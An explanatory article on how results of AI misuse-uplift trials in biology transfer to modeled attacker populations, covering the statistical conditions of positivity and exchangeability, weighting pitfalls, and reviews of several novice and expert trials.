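# Estimating AI misuse uplift for attackers unlike any trial volunteer

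## Uplift trials and the overlap condition

An AI uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system raises people's chance of completing a task. Some trials concern ordinary work, such as programming or legal research. Others concern misuse, because governments and AI companies want to know whether a model would help somebody who set out to cause serious harm. Attackers do not sign up for experiments, so analysts measure uplift in volunteers and apply the result to a modeled population of attackers. Statisticians call this step transport. It requires that every kind of attacker in the model have some chance of appearing among the volunteers, a condition called positivity, or overlap. Where the condition fails, the trial has no data on some of the attackers, and any estimate of their uplift comes from outside the trial.

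### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials take their design from medicine. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign some to use the AI system and the rest to use only a baseline, most often the ordinary internet. Both groups then attempt the same task. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in AI access, so the difference in their success rates estimates the effect of that access. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so the task is a harmless substitute that requires similar skills.

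*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. Network blocks kept the second group from using language models. Over eight weeks, the novices worked without human help on five laboratory tasks that stand in for a longer procedure. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which is no evidence of a difference in either direction. On one of those tasks, growing cells in culture, the rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

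Results depend heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems than those with the internet only. Results also depend on the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, points out that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so an "internet-only" group may get some AI help anyway.

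*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting uses of "uplift". Some authors mean any gain in human performance from AI, others mean help to bad actors in particular, and OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance between model versions. The narrow sense that matters for transport is the change that access to an AI system causes in a person's chance of completing a task, compared with a stated baseline. This change can be zero or negative.

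### Why volunteers and attackers can have different averages

A trial's main result is the average uplift among its participants. Another group's average will differ only if uplift varies with some characteristic of the person and that characteristic is more common in one group than in the other. Statisticians call a characteristic that changes the size of the uplift an effect modifier. Suppose AI access adds 2 points for people of ordinary persistence and 4 points for very persistent people. A trial of volunteers with ordinary persistence will then understate the uplift for a population of very persistent attackers, even if the trial is well run.

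Volunteers come to differ from the wider population in stages. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes how investigators set eligibility rules, invite some of the people who meet them, and enroll those who agree. Consent alone can remove most people. In a heart-surgery trial reanalyzed in *Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), 1,319 of 2,099 eligible patients declined random assignment to a treatment.

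The problem is worse in misuse research. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. These experts explained that researchers cannot recruit malicious actors, so they recruit students, professionals or domain experts instead, whose motives and constraints differ systematically from an adversary's.

If AI access added the same number of points for everybody, the volunteers' average would be right for any population. Hong and colleagues looked for effect modifiers in their cell-culture results and found that neither prior biology experience (P = 0.27) nor prior experience with language models (P = 0.12) detectably changed the effect. This is weak evidence that the effect is uniform, because the tests were exploratory, covered a single task, and compared novices with slightly more experienced novices.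 The trial admitted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant techniques. Hong and colleagues also suggest that people with domain knowledge can spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions, which would make skill an effect modifier.

### An invented trial with one empty cell

In a hypothetical trial, researchers record two covariates, which are characteristics measured before the trial starts: laboratory skill (none or partial) and persistence (ordinary or high). Each of the four possible combinations is a profile. Two hundred volunteers take part, with half of each profile using AI and half working without it. An analyst wants to know the average uplift in the target population, which is a modeled set of attackers. All the numbers are invented, and the success rates are assumed to have no sampling error.

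| Profile | Volunteers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, ordinary persistence | 120 | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 30% |
| No skill, high persistence | 40 | 8% | 12% | 4 points | 30% |
| Partial skill, ordinary persistence | 40 | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 20% |
| Partial skill, high persistence | 0 | unknown | unknown | *d* | 20% |

The average uplift among the 200 volunteers is only 3.0 points because 120 of them belong to the profile that gains least.

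Nobody in the trial combines partial skill with high persistence, but a reader could easily miss this because published trials usually describe their participants one trait at a time. Such a description would show 40 volunteers with partial skill and 40 with high persistence, so both traits would look well represented. A formal check can also fail to reveal the gap. In *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications*, Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022) require that each effect modifier's values in the target population lie within the trial's range. By this rule, a trial of adults with a body-mass index above 35 cannot be used for people below that figure. The invented trial meets this requirement for skill and persistence separately. It fails only the stricter condition, which Ling and colleagues also state, that applies to all the covariates together.

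### The transport formula

An analyst can correct for differences between the mix of people among the volunteers and the mix among the attackers. The analyst estimates the uplift within each profile from the volunteers, then averages those estimates, weighting each by the profile's share among the attackers.

In symbols, let *X* be a person's profile, and let *S* be 1 for trial participants and 0 for attackers. Let *A* be 1 for AI access and 0 for the baseline, and let *Y* be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Write *Y*¹ for the outcome a person would have with AI and *Y*⁰ for the outcome the same person would have without it. For a list of separate profiles, the formula that Dahabreh and colleagues derive in their 2018 tutorial becomes:

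E(Y¹ − Y⁰ | S = 0) = Σₓ { E(Y | X = x, S = 1, A = 1) − E(Y | X = x, S = 1, A = 0) } × Pr(X = x | S = 0)

The left side is the average uplift among attackers, which nobody can observe. On the right, the term in curly brackets is the uplift the trial found for profile *x*, and the last factor is the share of attackers with that profile. The sum runs over every profile that attackers have.

For the invented trial it comes to

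0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.20 × *d* = 2.8 + 0.2*d*.

The three profiles with volunteers contribute 2.8 percentage points. The empty cell contributes a fifth of *d*, and the trial provides no data on *d*. The uncovered share, the fraction of the target population whose profiles no trial participant has, is 20%.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) used the same split in *Transportability without positivity*. They deleted all the women from the data of a real trial of two ways to offer tests for sexually transmitted infections, then examined what could be learned from the remaining data about a simulated clinic where 57% of the patients were women. The clinic's average breaks into a part for men and a part for women. The clinic's records supply the two shares and the trial supplies the men's outcomes, but the women's outcomes are missing, as *d* is.

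### What has to be true for the formula to work

The right side of the formula uses only quantities from the trial or from the model of the attackers. It equals the left side only if randomization worked and being in a study does not by itself change people's outcomes. Two further conditions concern applying the volunteers' results to attackers.

Exchangeability is the condition that trial participants and attackers with the same measured profile would have the same average outcomes, with AI and without it:

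E(Yᵃ | X = x, S = 1) = E(Yᵃ | X = x, S = 0), for *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 and every profile *x* found among attackers.

Positivity is the condition that every relevant profile in the target population has a chance above zero of appearing in the trial:

Pr(S = 1 | X = x) > 0, for every *x* with Pr(X = x | S = 0) > 0.

In the invented trial, exchangeability means that attackers with no skill and ordinary persistence would succeed 4% of the time without AI and 6% with it, the same rates as volunteers with that profile. Estimating uplift alone requires only that the difference between the two rates be the same for attackers and volunteers with the same profile. If those attackers instead succeeded 7% of the time without AI and 9% with it, the volunteers' success rates would be wrong for them, but the uplift would still be 2 percentage points. Dahabreh and colleagues show that this weaker assumption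 identifies the average effect, but not the two success rates.

Trial data cannot confirm exchangeability, because nobody has the attackers' outcomes to compare with the volunteers'. Dahabreh and colleagues call it a "strong and untestable assumption". Positivity can be partly checked, because anyone with the trial's data and a list of attacker profiles can look up which profiles occur among the volunteers.

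Making one condition more plausible makes the other harder to meet. Exchangeability is easier to believe when profiles are detailed, since two people who match on skill, persistence, education and experience with AI are more alike than two who match only on skill. But each added detail increases the number of profiles. Ten yes-or-no covariates make 1,024 profiles, and the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, so a trial of that size would leave most profiles empty. An analyst can reduce the number of profiles by dropping a covariate. If the invented trial had never recorded persistence, its 40 partially skilled volunteers would stand for all partially skilled attackers, and the table would have no empty cell. But very persistent attackers with partial skill would still exist, and the analyst would be assuming, without any data, that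 they gain as much as partially skilled people of ordinary persistence.

Positivity has to hold only for the covariates that exchangeability requires. A trial in Boston has no participants from Chicago, but this isn't a problem if city makes no difference to outcomes among people with the same skill and persistence. Dahabreh and colleagues conclude, however, that when exchangeability requires every variable in the eligibility rules, analysts have to limit the target population to people the trial could have admitted.

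### Structural and random gaps

A trial may have no volunteers with a given profile because people with that profile could not have enrolled, or because they could have but none did. The first is a structural gap and the second a random gap. (Much of the literature calls them deterministic and stochastic.) The trial by Hong and colleagues limited volunteers' prior experience, which created a structural gap. No volunteer matches a modeled attacker with a year of practice in the relevant techniques, and enrolling more volunteers under the same limit would not add a match.

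Random gaps become less likely as trials grow. Suppose a profile makes up 1% of the people who would enroll. The chance that 153 volunteers include nobody with that profile is 0.99^153, or about 21%. With 500 volunteers, the chance falls below 1%. A random gap is compatible with positivity as the formula defines it, because the profile had a chance above zero of being included.

In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) describe a structural gap as a problem of identification, so even unlimited data from the same study design would not determine the answer. They describe a random gap as a problem of estimation, where the design could determine the answer but the sample does not. They discuss who receives a treatment, not who enters a trial, but note that transport relies on the same kind of conditions.

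They also show that an analyst needs background knowledge to tell which kind of gap is present, because the data can fit both. In their worked example, two yes-or-no covariates divide a sample into four groups, one of which contains 15 people who received the treatment and nobody who went without it. That pattern fits a population in which such people always receive the treatment equally as well as one in which 1% of them do not, but none of that 1% landed in the sample.

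For a trial, the enrollment protocol is the obvious source for judging whether an empty cell is structural or random. If the organizers of the invented trial turned away everyone with both partial skill and high persistence, the empty cell is structural. If they would have accepted such people but none replied to the advertisement, it is random, and a second round of recruitment might fill it.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Zivich and colleagues give the example of patients with a penicillin allergy, who occasionally receive penicillin by mistake. Their probability of receiving it is above zero, but too small to base an analysis on. Similarly, someone could have hidden a year of laboratory work from a trial's recruiters. Zivich and colleagues therefore require the probability to stay above some small positive threshold, which researchers must set using their knowledge of the subject.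 Some random gaps also remain at any sample size if the organizers score persistence on a continuous scale instead of sorting people into two groups, because exact matches become so rare.

In both cases, the answer in the invented example is 2.8 + 0.2*d* as long as the cell is empty.

### Why weighting cannot fill the cell

Many analysts transport a result by weighting the volunteers instead of working through the profiles one by one. They count each volunteer as more or less than one person so that the weighted sample resembles the target population. A volunteer's weight is the odds that a person with the same profile is an attacker rather than a volunteer. When every profile has volunteers, weighting and the transport formula give the same answer.

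The 200 invented volunteers can be compared with a sample of 200 modeled attackers, who divide into 60, 60, 40 and 40 across the four profiles. The profile with no skill and ordinary persistence has 60 attackers and 120 volunteers, so each of those volunteers gets a weight of 60/120, or 0.5. The highly persistent volunteers without skill each get 60/40, or 1.5, and those with partial skill and ordinary persistence each get 40/40, or 1. The last profile has 40 attackers and no volunteers, so its weight, 40/0, is undefined, and there is no volunteer to apply a weight to.

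In the treatment example of Zivich, Cole and Westreich, the calculation breaks down at this point with a division by zero. Transport can fail without an error. Software that computes weights only for trial participants never computes one for the empty profile, because no row of the trial's data belongs to it. The weights it does compute all fall between 0.5 and 1.5, so none looks unusual.

The only sign of the missing attackers is that the weights add up to 160 (60 + 60 + 40) instead of 200. An analyst who divides the weighted results by 200 gets 2.8 points, which is the right total only if *d* is zero. More often the analyst rescales the weights to sum to one, with good reason, because this keeps weighted success rates between 0 and 100%. Here that means dividing by 160, which gives 2.8/0.8 = 3.5 points and hides the shortfall without any warning.

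The figure of 3.5 points is the correct average uplift for the 80% of attackers whose profiles occur in the trial. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* observes that restricting an analysis to the region of overlap redefines the quantity under study and limits the inference to a subpopulation. Here the analyst has made that restriction without deciding to, and may well report the result as the uplift for "attackers".

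As an estimate for all the attackers, 3.5 points is right only if *d* is also 3.5. Partially skilled volunteers of ordinary persistence gain 5 points, and highly persistent volunteers without skill gain 4, so people with both traits would have to gain less than people with either trait alone. The rescaling implies this odd result, but nobody argued for it.

A more elaborate model of who takes part does not help, because it still assigns weights to the same 200 volunteers. Weights that sum to one can only average the measured uplifts of 2, 4 and 5 points, and none of those was measured on a person with both partial skill and high persistence. A logistic regression that treats skill and persistence as separate influences will give this empty profile a positive probability of participation, which the analyst may mistake for evidence that positivity holds.

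## Who takes part in uplift trials and who the modeled attackers are

The invented trial had one empty cell out of four. Real trials leave more cells empty, mostly because their organizers deliberately recruit beginners. Risk assessments also consider attackers who have some training, who already work in a laboratory, or who belong to a group. A trial provides data on such people only if its recruitment rules admit them and some of them answer the advertisements.

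### The largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June 26 and August 22, 2025. They advertised for participants in the Boston area at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Applicants had to be at least 18, know enough English to follow technical instructions, and be free for the whole study. The two-week limit on hands-on experience applied to cell culture and two other laboratory techniques. The organizers excluded anyone who could not complete safety training or who refused random assignment.

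Of the 153 people who enrolled, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, 32% from other areas of science and engineering, and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or less.

The schedule probably influenced who applied. Participants worked 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week, in either the morning or the afternoon. Few people with a full-time day job could have managed this, but students on summer break could. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

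Hong and colleagues wanted to imitate a beginner who learns laboratory skills without a teacher. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and received goals but no instructions. They had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they were not allowed to study the tasks at home. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests turned off.

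Only nine people finished all three core tasks, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, so the comparison is imprecise. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more people to finish, and the forecasters they surveyed had also expected many more. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

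After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise answer. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task was 1.42, meaning the success rate was 42% higher with AI than without it. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability according to the model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with AI lowering the success rate.

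The figure of 1.42 is a prediction for new participants as well as new tasks, but the model assumes that new participants vary in the same way as the 153 who enrolled. The figure is therefore not an estimate for a different population, and the data don't show how an experienced laboratory worker would do.

Participants with AI did get further in the work. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. It also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. An analyst's estimate of uplift for attackers therefore depends on whether it counts partial progress or only finished work.

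### What the experience cap leaves out

The cap on prior experience creates a structural gap, but how many attackers it leaves uncovered depends on what "partial skill" means.

The cap applies only to hands-on practice in three techniques. It does not limit other laboratory work, so a chemist with years of lab experience could have enrolled. It also does not limit knowledge, and half the participants came from biological fields, so the trial has data on people who know some biology but have hardly practiced it.

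About 16% of the participants, or roughly two dozen people, scored above 10 on the survey's 30-point scale. Even they had at most two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques, so they were still novices. Treating them as stand-ins for partially skilled attackers would wrongly suggest that the trial covers this profile.

Participants also gained practice during the trial. After five weeks, someone who had attended every session had spent 100 hours in the laboratory. It is still hard to use the later tasks as evidence about partially skilled people, because random assignment took place before anyone had acquired this skill. One later task was open only to participants who had succeeded at cell culture, and a larger share of the AI group did so. If AI helped weaker participants succeed, the AI group at the later task included people who would not have gotten that far alone. Comparing the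 groups at that stage would mix the effect of AI with differences between the people who remained in each group.

Hong and colleagues give the same warning about their results for individual tasks. They add that participants chose which tasks to attempt and that some tasks became available later than others.

### Other trials of novices

Three smaller studies also recruited novices, though each used its own definition of the word.

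Zhang and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio recruited 57 people who described themselves as new to biology. Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python, and most completed a single programming task. The researchers randomly assigned these 47 to AI or to the internet alone. The other ten alternated between the two from task to task.

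The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the odds ratio here is larger than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a virology task for which every participant received a key research paper. Participants with AI averaged 0.534 on that task and those without it averaged 0.582, a difference that Zhang does not consider meaningful.

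None of the ten participants with scientific training attempted the programming tasks, and none of the 47 programmers answered the written questions. Because the two groups did different tasks, an analyst cannot use the results to learn whether people with scientific training gain more from AI than people without it.

The study also includes expert biologists, who answered the questions in four of the task sets without AI. Novices with AI beat them on three of the four, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had at least an hour and a half. Because no expert worked with AI, the study has only one of the two success rates that the transport formula requires for experts, and it cannot estimate their uplift.

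*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used the internet alone, to attempt a three-day laboratory task chosen for its safety. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without it. Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without it.

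By either measure, the final difference between the groups is one person, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say the pilot was too small for statistically significant results. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates also reflect help that a lone attacker might not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not report the participants' education or fields of work, but recommend that future studies record such details for each person.

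They also explain that a task for measuring uplift should be one that few or no people can complete without AI, because otherwise there is little room for improvement. By this standard, their own task was too easy. Organizers therefore have a reason to recruit novices, since partially skilled people would often succeed without AI. But if a task is too hard, a real effect is difficult to detect, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where only nine of 153 people finished.

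Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial whose participants had even less relevant education. The trial compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An outside provider recruited people who had not studied science or engineering and had no education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody tested them in a laboratory.

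Twenty people completed the study, ten with each model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median was zero in both groups. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, and the other nine averaged about 1.1.

Nobody in this trial worked without AI, so it measured the difference between two models, not uplift over a baseline. Reflection AI nonetheless concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novice attackers. The scores give this some support, because 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. If zero is the lowest possible score, AI cannot have raised their results. But the participants had no scientific education and only five hours to work, so the conclusion may not apply to an attacker who studied biology at university or kept trying for months.

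### A trial with trained biologists

For an earlier study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, some participants used GPT-4 and the internet while others used only the internet. All answered questions in writing.

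AI access raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes the uplift as mild at most.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because far more capable models have replaced GPT-4. Anthropic has since tested some of its own models with PhD-level biologists, again on written work. Such studies show that companies can recruit skilled volunteers. The laboratory trials lack them because the organizers chose to study novices. Recruiting can therefore narrow the gap in skill between volunteers and attackers, but not the gap in harmful intent.

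A laboratory trial of novices leaves out experts, and a written trial of experts does not fill that gap. When biologists with doctorates answer questions about a procedure, their answers don't show how AI would change their success in the laboratory. Combining the two kinds of trial would require assuming that skill affects uplift the same way on paper as in the laboratory. The results for novices give little reason to expect this, since Zhang found a large improvement on computer-based tasks while Hong and colleagues found no clear improvement in the laboratory.

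### The attackers in risk assessments

Because no sample of attackers exists, analysts describe types of attackers and make assumptions about each. Chan and colleagues distinguish lone actors, organized groups, insiders and states. They argue that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while a lack of expertise and the difficulty of physical work still limit them. Groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can use the same information better. Insiders can bypass the authorization and monitoring that would stop an outsider. States gain less relative to what they can already do, though even a small gain could matter given their resources.

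These judgments are plausible, but they are not based on measured uplift in people of each type. Chan and colleagues themselves want evaluations to report uplift separately for each kind of user and advise against extrapolating from a single population.

They also suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete novices, for much the same reasons that Hong and colleagues gave. Experts in neighboring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the relevant field would mostly gain speed and breadth, because they already have basic competence.

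If this is right, uplift rises with training up to some point and then levels off or falls. The trial by Hong and colleagues covers only the beginning of that curve, from no training to university study with little practice. OpenAI's study covers people further along, and its experts gained more on average than its students, which does not obviously fit the pattern. But the gains were too uncertain to show whether the pattern holds, and an expert's gain in written accuracy may not lead to more success in a laboratory. An analyst who estimates uplift along the rest of the curve is relying on a theory of who benefits from AI.

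Attackers can also differ in what counts as success. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that researchers begin with an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker's motives and resources, and choose the outcome to fit. The outcome might be whether an unskilled person working alone finishes a task with limited equipment, or how much of a product a different attacker can make. If a trial recorded only whether people finished, researchers cannot estimate AI's effect on the amount produced by reweighting the participants.

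Working conditions also matter. Every participant in the trial by Hong and colleagues had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies. A lone attacker would probably have to obtain both, which the trial did not test. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not show whether participants could have set up a working laboratory by themselves. The trial matches a lone novice better than any other type of attacker, but even a lone novice's situation differs from it in this important way. Weighting cannot correct for the difference, because no volunteer worked without the laboratory.

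Insiders are missing for a different reason. They have a laboratory, as the volunteers did, but a typical insider would also have more experience than the cap allowed. The Los Alamos pilot does not solve this problem, because its organizers selected employees of a research institution who had never done this kind of laboratory work.

### Why individual results do not give a group's uplift

The covariates in these trials describe individual volunteers, and the outcomes measure what each volunteer achieved. To estimate uplift for an organized group from these data, an analyst has to assume how its members work together.

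Suppose each person has a 5% chance of completing a task without AI and a 7% chance with it, so individual uplift is 2 percentage points. Three people attempt the task separately, and the group succeeds if at least one does. If their results are independent, the group's chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, without AI and 1 − 0.93³, or about 19.6%, with it. The group's uplift is about 5.3 points, more than twice the individual figure.

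If the members instead always succeed or fail together, for example because they all make the same mistakes, three people do no better than one and the uplift stays at 2 points. A group might also divide the work so that each member does what they are best at, and then one person's chance of doing everything alone is the wrong starting point for estimating the group's chance. The individual trial results are compatible with all of these possibilities.

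Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their participants apart to prevent copying, because they had lone attackers in mind. They note that a threat model involving groups would call for a different choice. RAND, a research institute, used teams in a 2024 exercise in which researchers played attackers and wrote plans. Chan and colleagues report that the plans made with AI did not differ significantly in viability from those made without it. The exercise provides some evidence about teams that plan together, but none about teams in a laboratory.

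### Which profiles the trials cover

To transport a result, an analyst also has to decide how common each type of attacker is. In the invented example, a fifth of the attackers combined partial skill with high persistence, but that figure was an assumption, and another analyst might have chosen half. The uncovered share therefore depends on the analyst's beliefs about attackers as well as on who enrolled.

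The table below compares the five trials with six attacker profiles. "Present" means people with this education or skill took part both with and without AI, unless noted. "Excluded by rule" means the recruitment criteria kept them out. "Absent" means they were missing for another reason, given in the table. "Unclear" means the published description of the participants does not show whether they took part. The table omits harmful intent, which no volunteer has.

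The first four profiles describe people acting alone. "Partial skill" here means some biological education and several months of practice in the relevant techniques. None of the trials clearly includes people with that background.

| Attacker profile | Hong and colleagues | Zhang | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Reflection AI | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biological education | Present | Present | Unclear | Present, but only with AI | Excluded by rule |
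| Biological education, little practice | Present | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded by rule | Present |
| Partial skill | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Unclear |
| Expert biologist | Excluded by rule | Absent: experts worked only without AI | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Present |
| Insider with skill and laboratory access | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Absent: a written task does not test access |
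| Organized group | Absent: individuals only | Absent: individuals only | Absent: individuals only | Absent: individuals only | Absent: individuals only |

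## Harmful intent as a trait no volunteer has

That table leaves out harmful intent, the most extreme difference between volunteers and attackers. Every attacker has it by definition and, as far as anyone can tell, no volunteer does. If an analyst includes intent as a covariate, no attacker shares a profile with any volunteer, so the uncovered share is 100%.

In the invented trial, adding intent doubles the number of profiles from four to eight. All 200 volunteers fall into the four profiles without harmful intent, and all the attackers fall into the four with it. The average uplift among attackers becomes

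0.30 × *d*₁ + 0.30 × *d*₂ + 0.20 × *d*₃ + 0.20 × *d*₄,

where all four values of *d* are unknown. The measured uplifts of 2, 4 and 5 points no longer appear, because they belong to profiles that no attacker has. Weighting also fails, and this time the failure is obvious: every volunteer's weight is zero, and an analyst cannot rescale weights that add up to zero.

This gap is built into how trials recruit, because organizers would have to turn away any applicant they learned was planning an attack. Someone could hide such a plan and enroll, but the organizers would record them as an ordinary volunteer, so the data would still include nobody with known harmful intent.

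### Dropping intent from the covariates

Analysts usually avoid this problem by leaving intent out of the covariates, often without comment. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's paper from Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes six attributes for describing attackers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The list omits motive, so an analyst who used these six attributes as covariates would leave out intent.

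Without intent, the eight invented profiles merge back into four. The estimate returns to 2.8 + 0.2*d*, and the only empty cell is again the one for partial skill with high persistence. In exchange, the analyst has to assume that volunteers and attackers who match on the remaining covariates gain equally from AI:

E(Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x, S = 1) = E(Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x, S = 0), where *X* no longer includes intent.

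This is the weaker form of exchangeability, which concerns only uplift. It now includes the claim that harmful intent does not change uplift once the other covariates are known.

Leaving harmful intent out of the profile avoids the visible problem that no volunteer has it, but requires an untestable assumption that volunteers and attackers with the same profile would succeed equally often. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure of this assumption, known as exchangeability, with a bias function, which is the volunteers' average outcome minus the target population's for people with the same profile. Suppose volunteers with no skill and ordinary persistence succeed 4% of the time without AI and 6% with it, while attackers with that profile would succeed 5% and 10% of the time. The bias is −1 point without AI and −4 points with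 it, so the volunteers' uplift is 3 points too low for the attackers.

Zivich and colleagues argue that dropping a covariate is a stricter assumption than keeping it, even though the simpler analysis looks more cautious, because dropping it amounts to a model in which the covariate's contribution is exactly zero. When they dropped gender in their testing-clinic example, they overestimated the benefit for the clinic's patients.

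There is still a good case for dropping covariates that do not change the effect. *Implications of Interactions in Treatment Comparisons*, an essay on the statistician Frank Harrell's website, simulates a trial of 2,461 people aged 50 or over and applies the result to people under 50. When the treatment worked equally well at every age, measured as an odds ratio, the trial gave a good estimate for the younger group even though the age ranges did not overlap. In a second simulation, the effect changed with age, but a test on the trial's data gave little evidence of this (P = 0.28). Analysts could at least run that weak test because the participants' ages varied, but they cannot run one for intent in uplift trials, where intent does not vary.

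The possible error is also larger for intent than for other covariates. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) shows that the error from omitting an effect modifier equals the modifier's strength multiplied by its imbalance. Strength is how much the modifier changes the effect, and imbalance is how much its distribution differs between the trial and the target population after adjustment for the other covariates.

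Among unskilled people in the invented trial, high persistence adds 2 points to the uplift. A quarter of the unskilled volunteers are highly persistent, compared with half of the unskilled attackers. Leaving persistence out of the adjustment would therefore cause an error of 0.25 × 2, or half a point, for this group. Harmful intent is present in all of the attackers and none of the volunteers, and no adjustment reduces that difference. If intent also added 2 points, leaving it out would cause an error of 2 points.

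### How intent could change uplift

Intent can change uplift only through what people do and the conditions they work in, because a motive has no direct effect on a laboratory procedure. Two people who take the same steps with the same equipment and the same AI advice should get the same result, whatever their reasons. This is the best argument for leaving intent out of uplift estimates. However, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that behavior and conditions differ so much between harmless and malicious tasks that findings from harmless tasks do not readily apply to malicious ones. For example, attackers hide their methods, while participants in ordinary studies work toward openly stated criteria.

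Attackers may differ from volunteers in their working hours, persistence after failure, tolerance of risk, need for secrecy, and access to helpers and materials. Researchers can only reason about whether most of these differences raise or lower uplift, because the trial by Hong and colleagues held conditions nearly constant.

**Hours worked.** The trial's 39 sessions allowed each volunteer at most 156 hours, and volunteers attended 37 sessions on average. They could not study the tasks at home. An attacker might work full time for a year, or only at night after a job. Extra hours would reduce uplift if AI mainly saves time. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, and half of the internet group by about day 45, so the internet group might have caught up in a longer trial. On harder tasks, extra hours could increase uplift, because people may need weeks of practice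 before good advice determines whether they succeed. All the volunteers had the same schedule, so we cannot tell from the trial which effect is larger.

A persistent person may gain more from AI, because each failed attempt produces a new problem to ask about, or less, because they would eventually have found the answer online without it. Volunteers do vary in persistence. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and 25 of the 153 quit early or missed more than four sessions.

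Among the 128 volunteers who kept attending, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it. The published totals imply that among the other 25, two of 13 with AI succeeded and two of 12 without it. AI therefore appears to have helped only the people who stayed, which would fit with persistence increasing uplift. But the group of 25 is very small, and attendance was recorded during the trial, so AI access may have influenced who stayed. Because volunteers were paid, their attendance also partly reflects how much they wanted the money.

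**Risk tolerance.** Someone willing to take risks may act on AI advice that a cautious person would spend days checking. This increases uplift if the advice is right and reduces it if the advice is wrong. In the trial's molecular cloning task, the models often recommended incorrect materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. Volunteers presumably differed in risk tolerance, but the trial gave them little chance to show it because the organizers chose low-hazard tasks and excluded anyone who refused to follow the safety rules.

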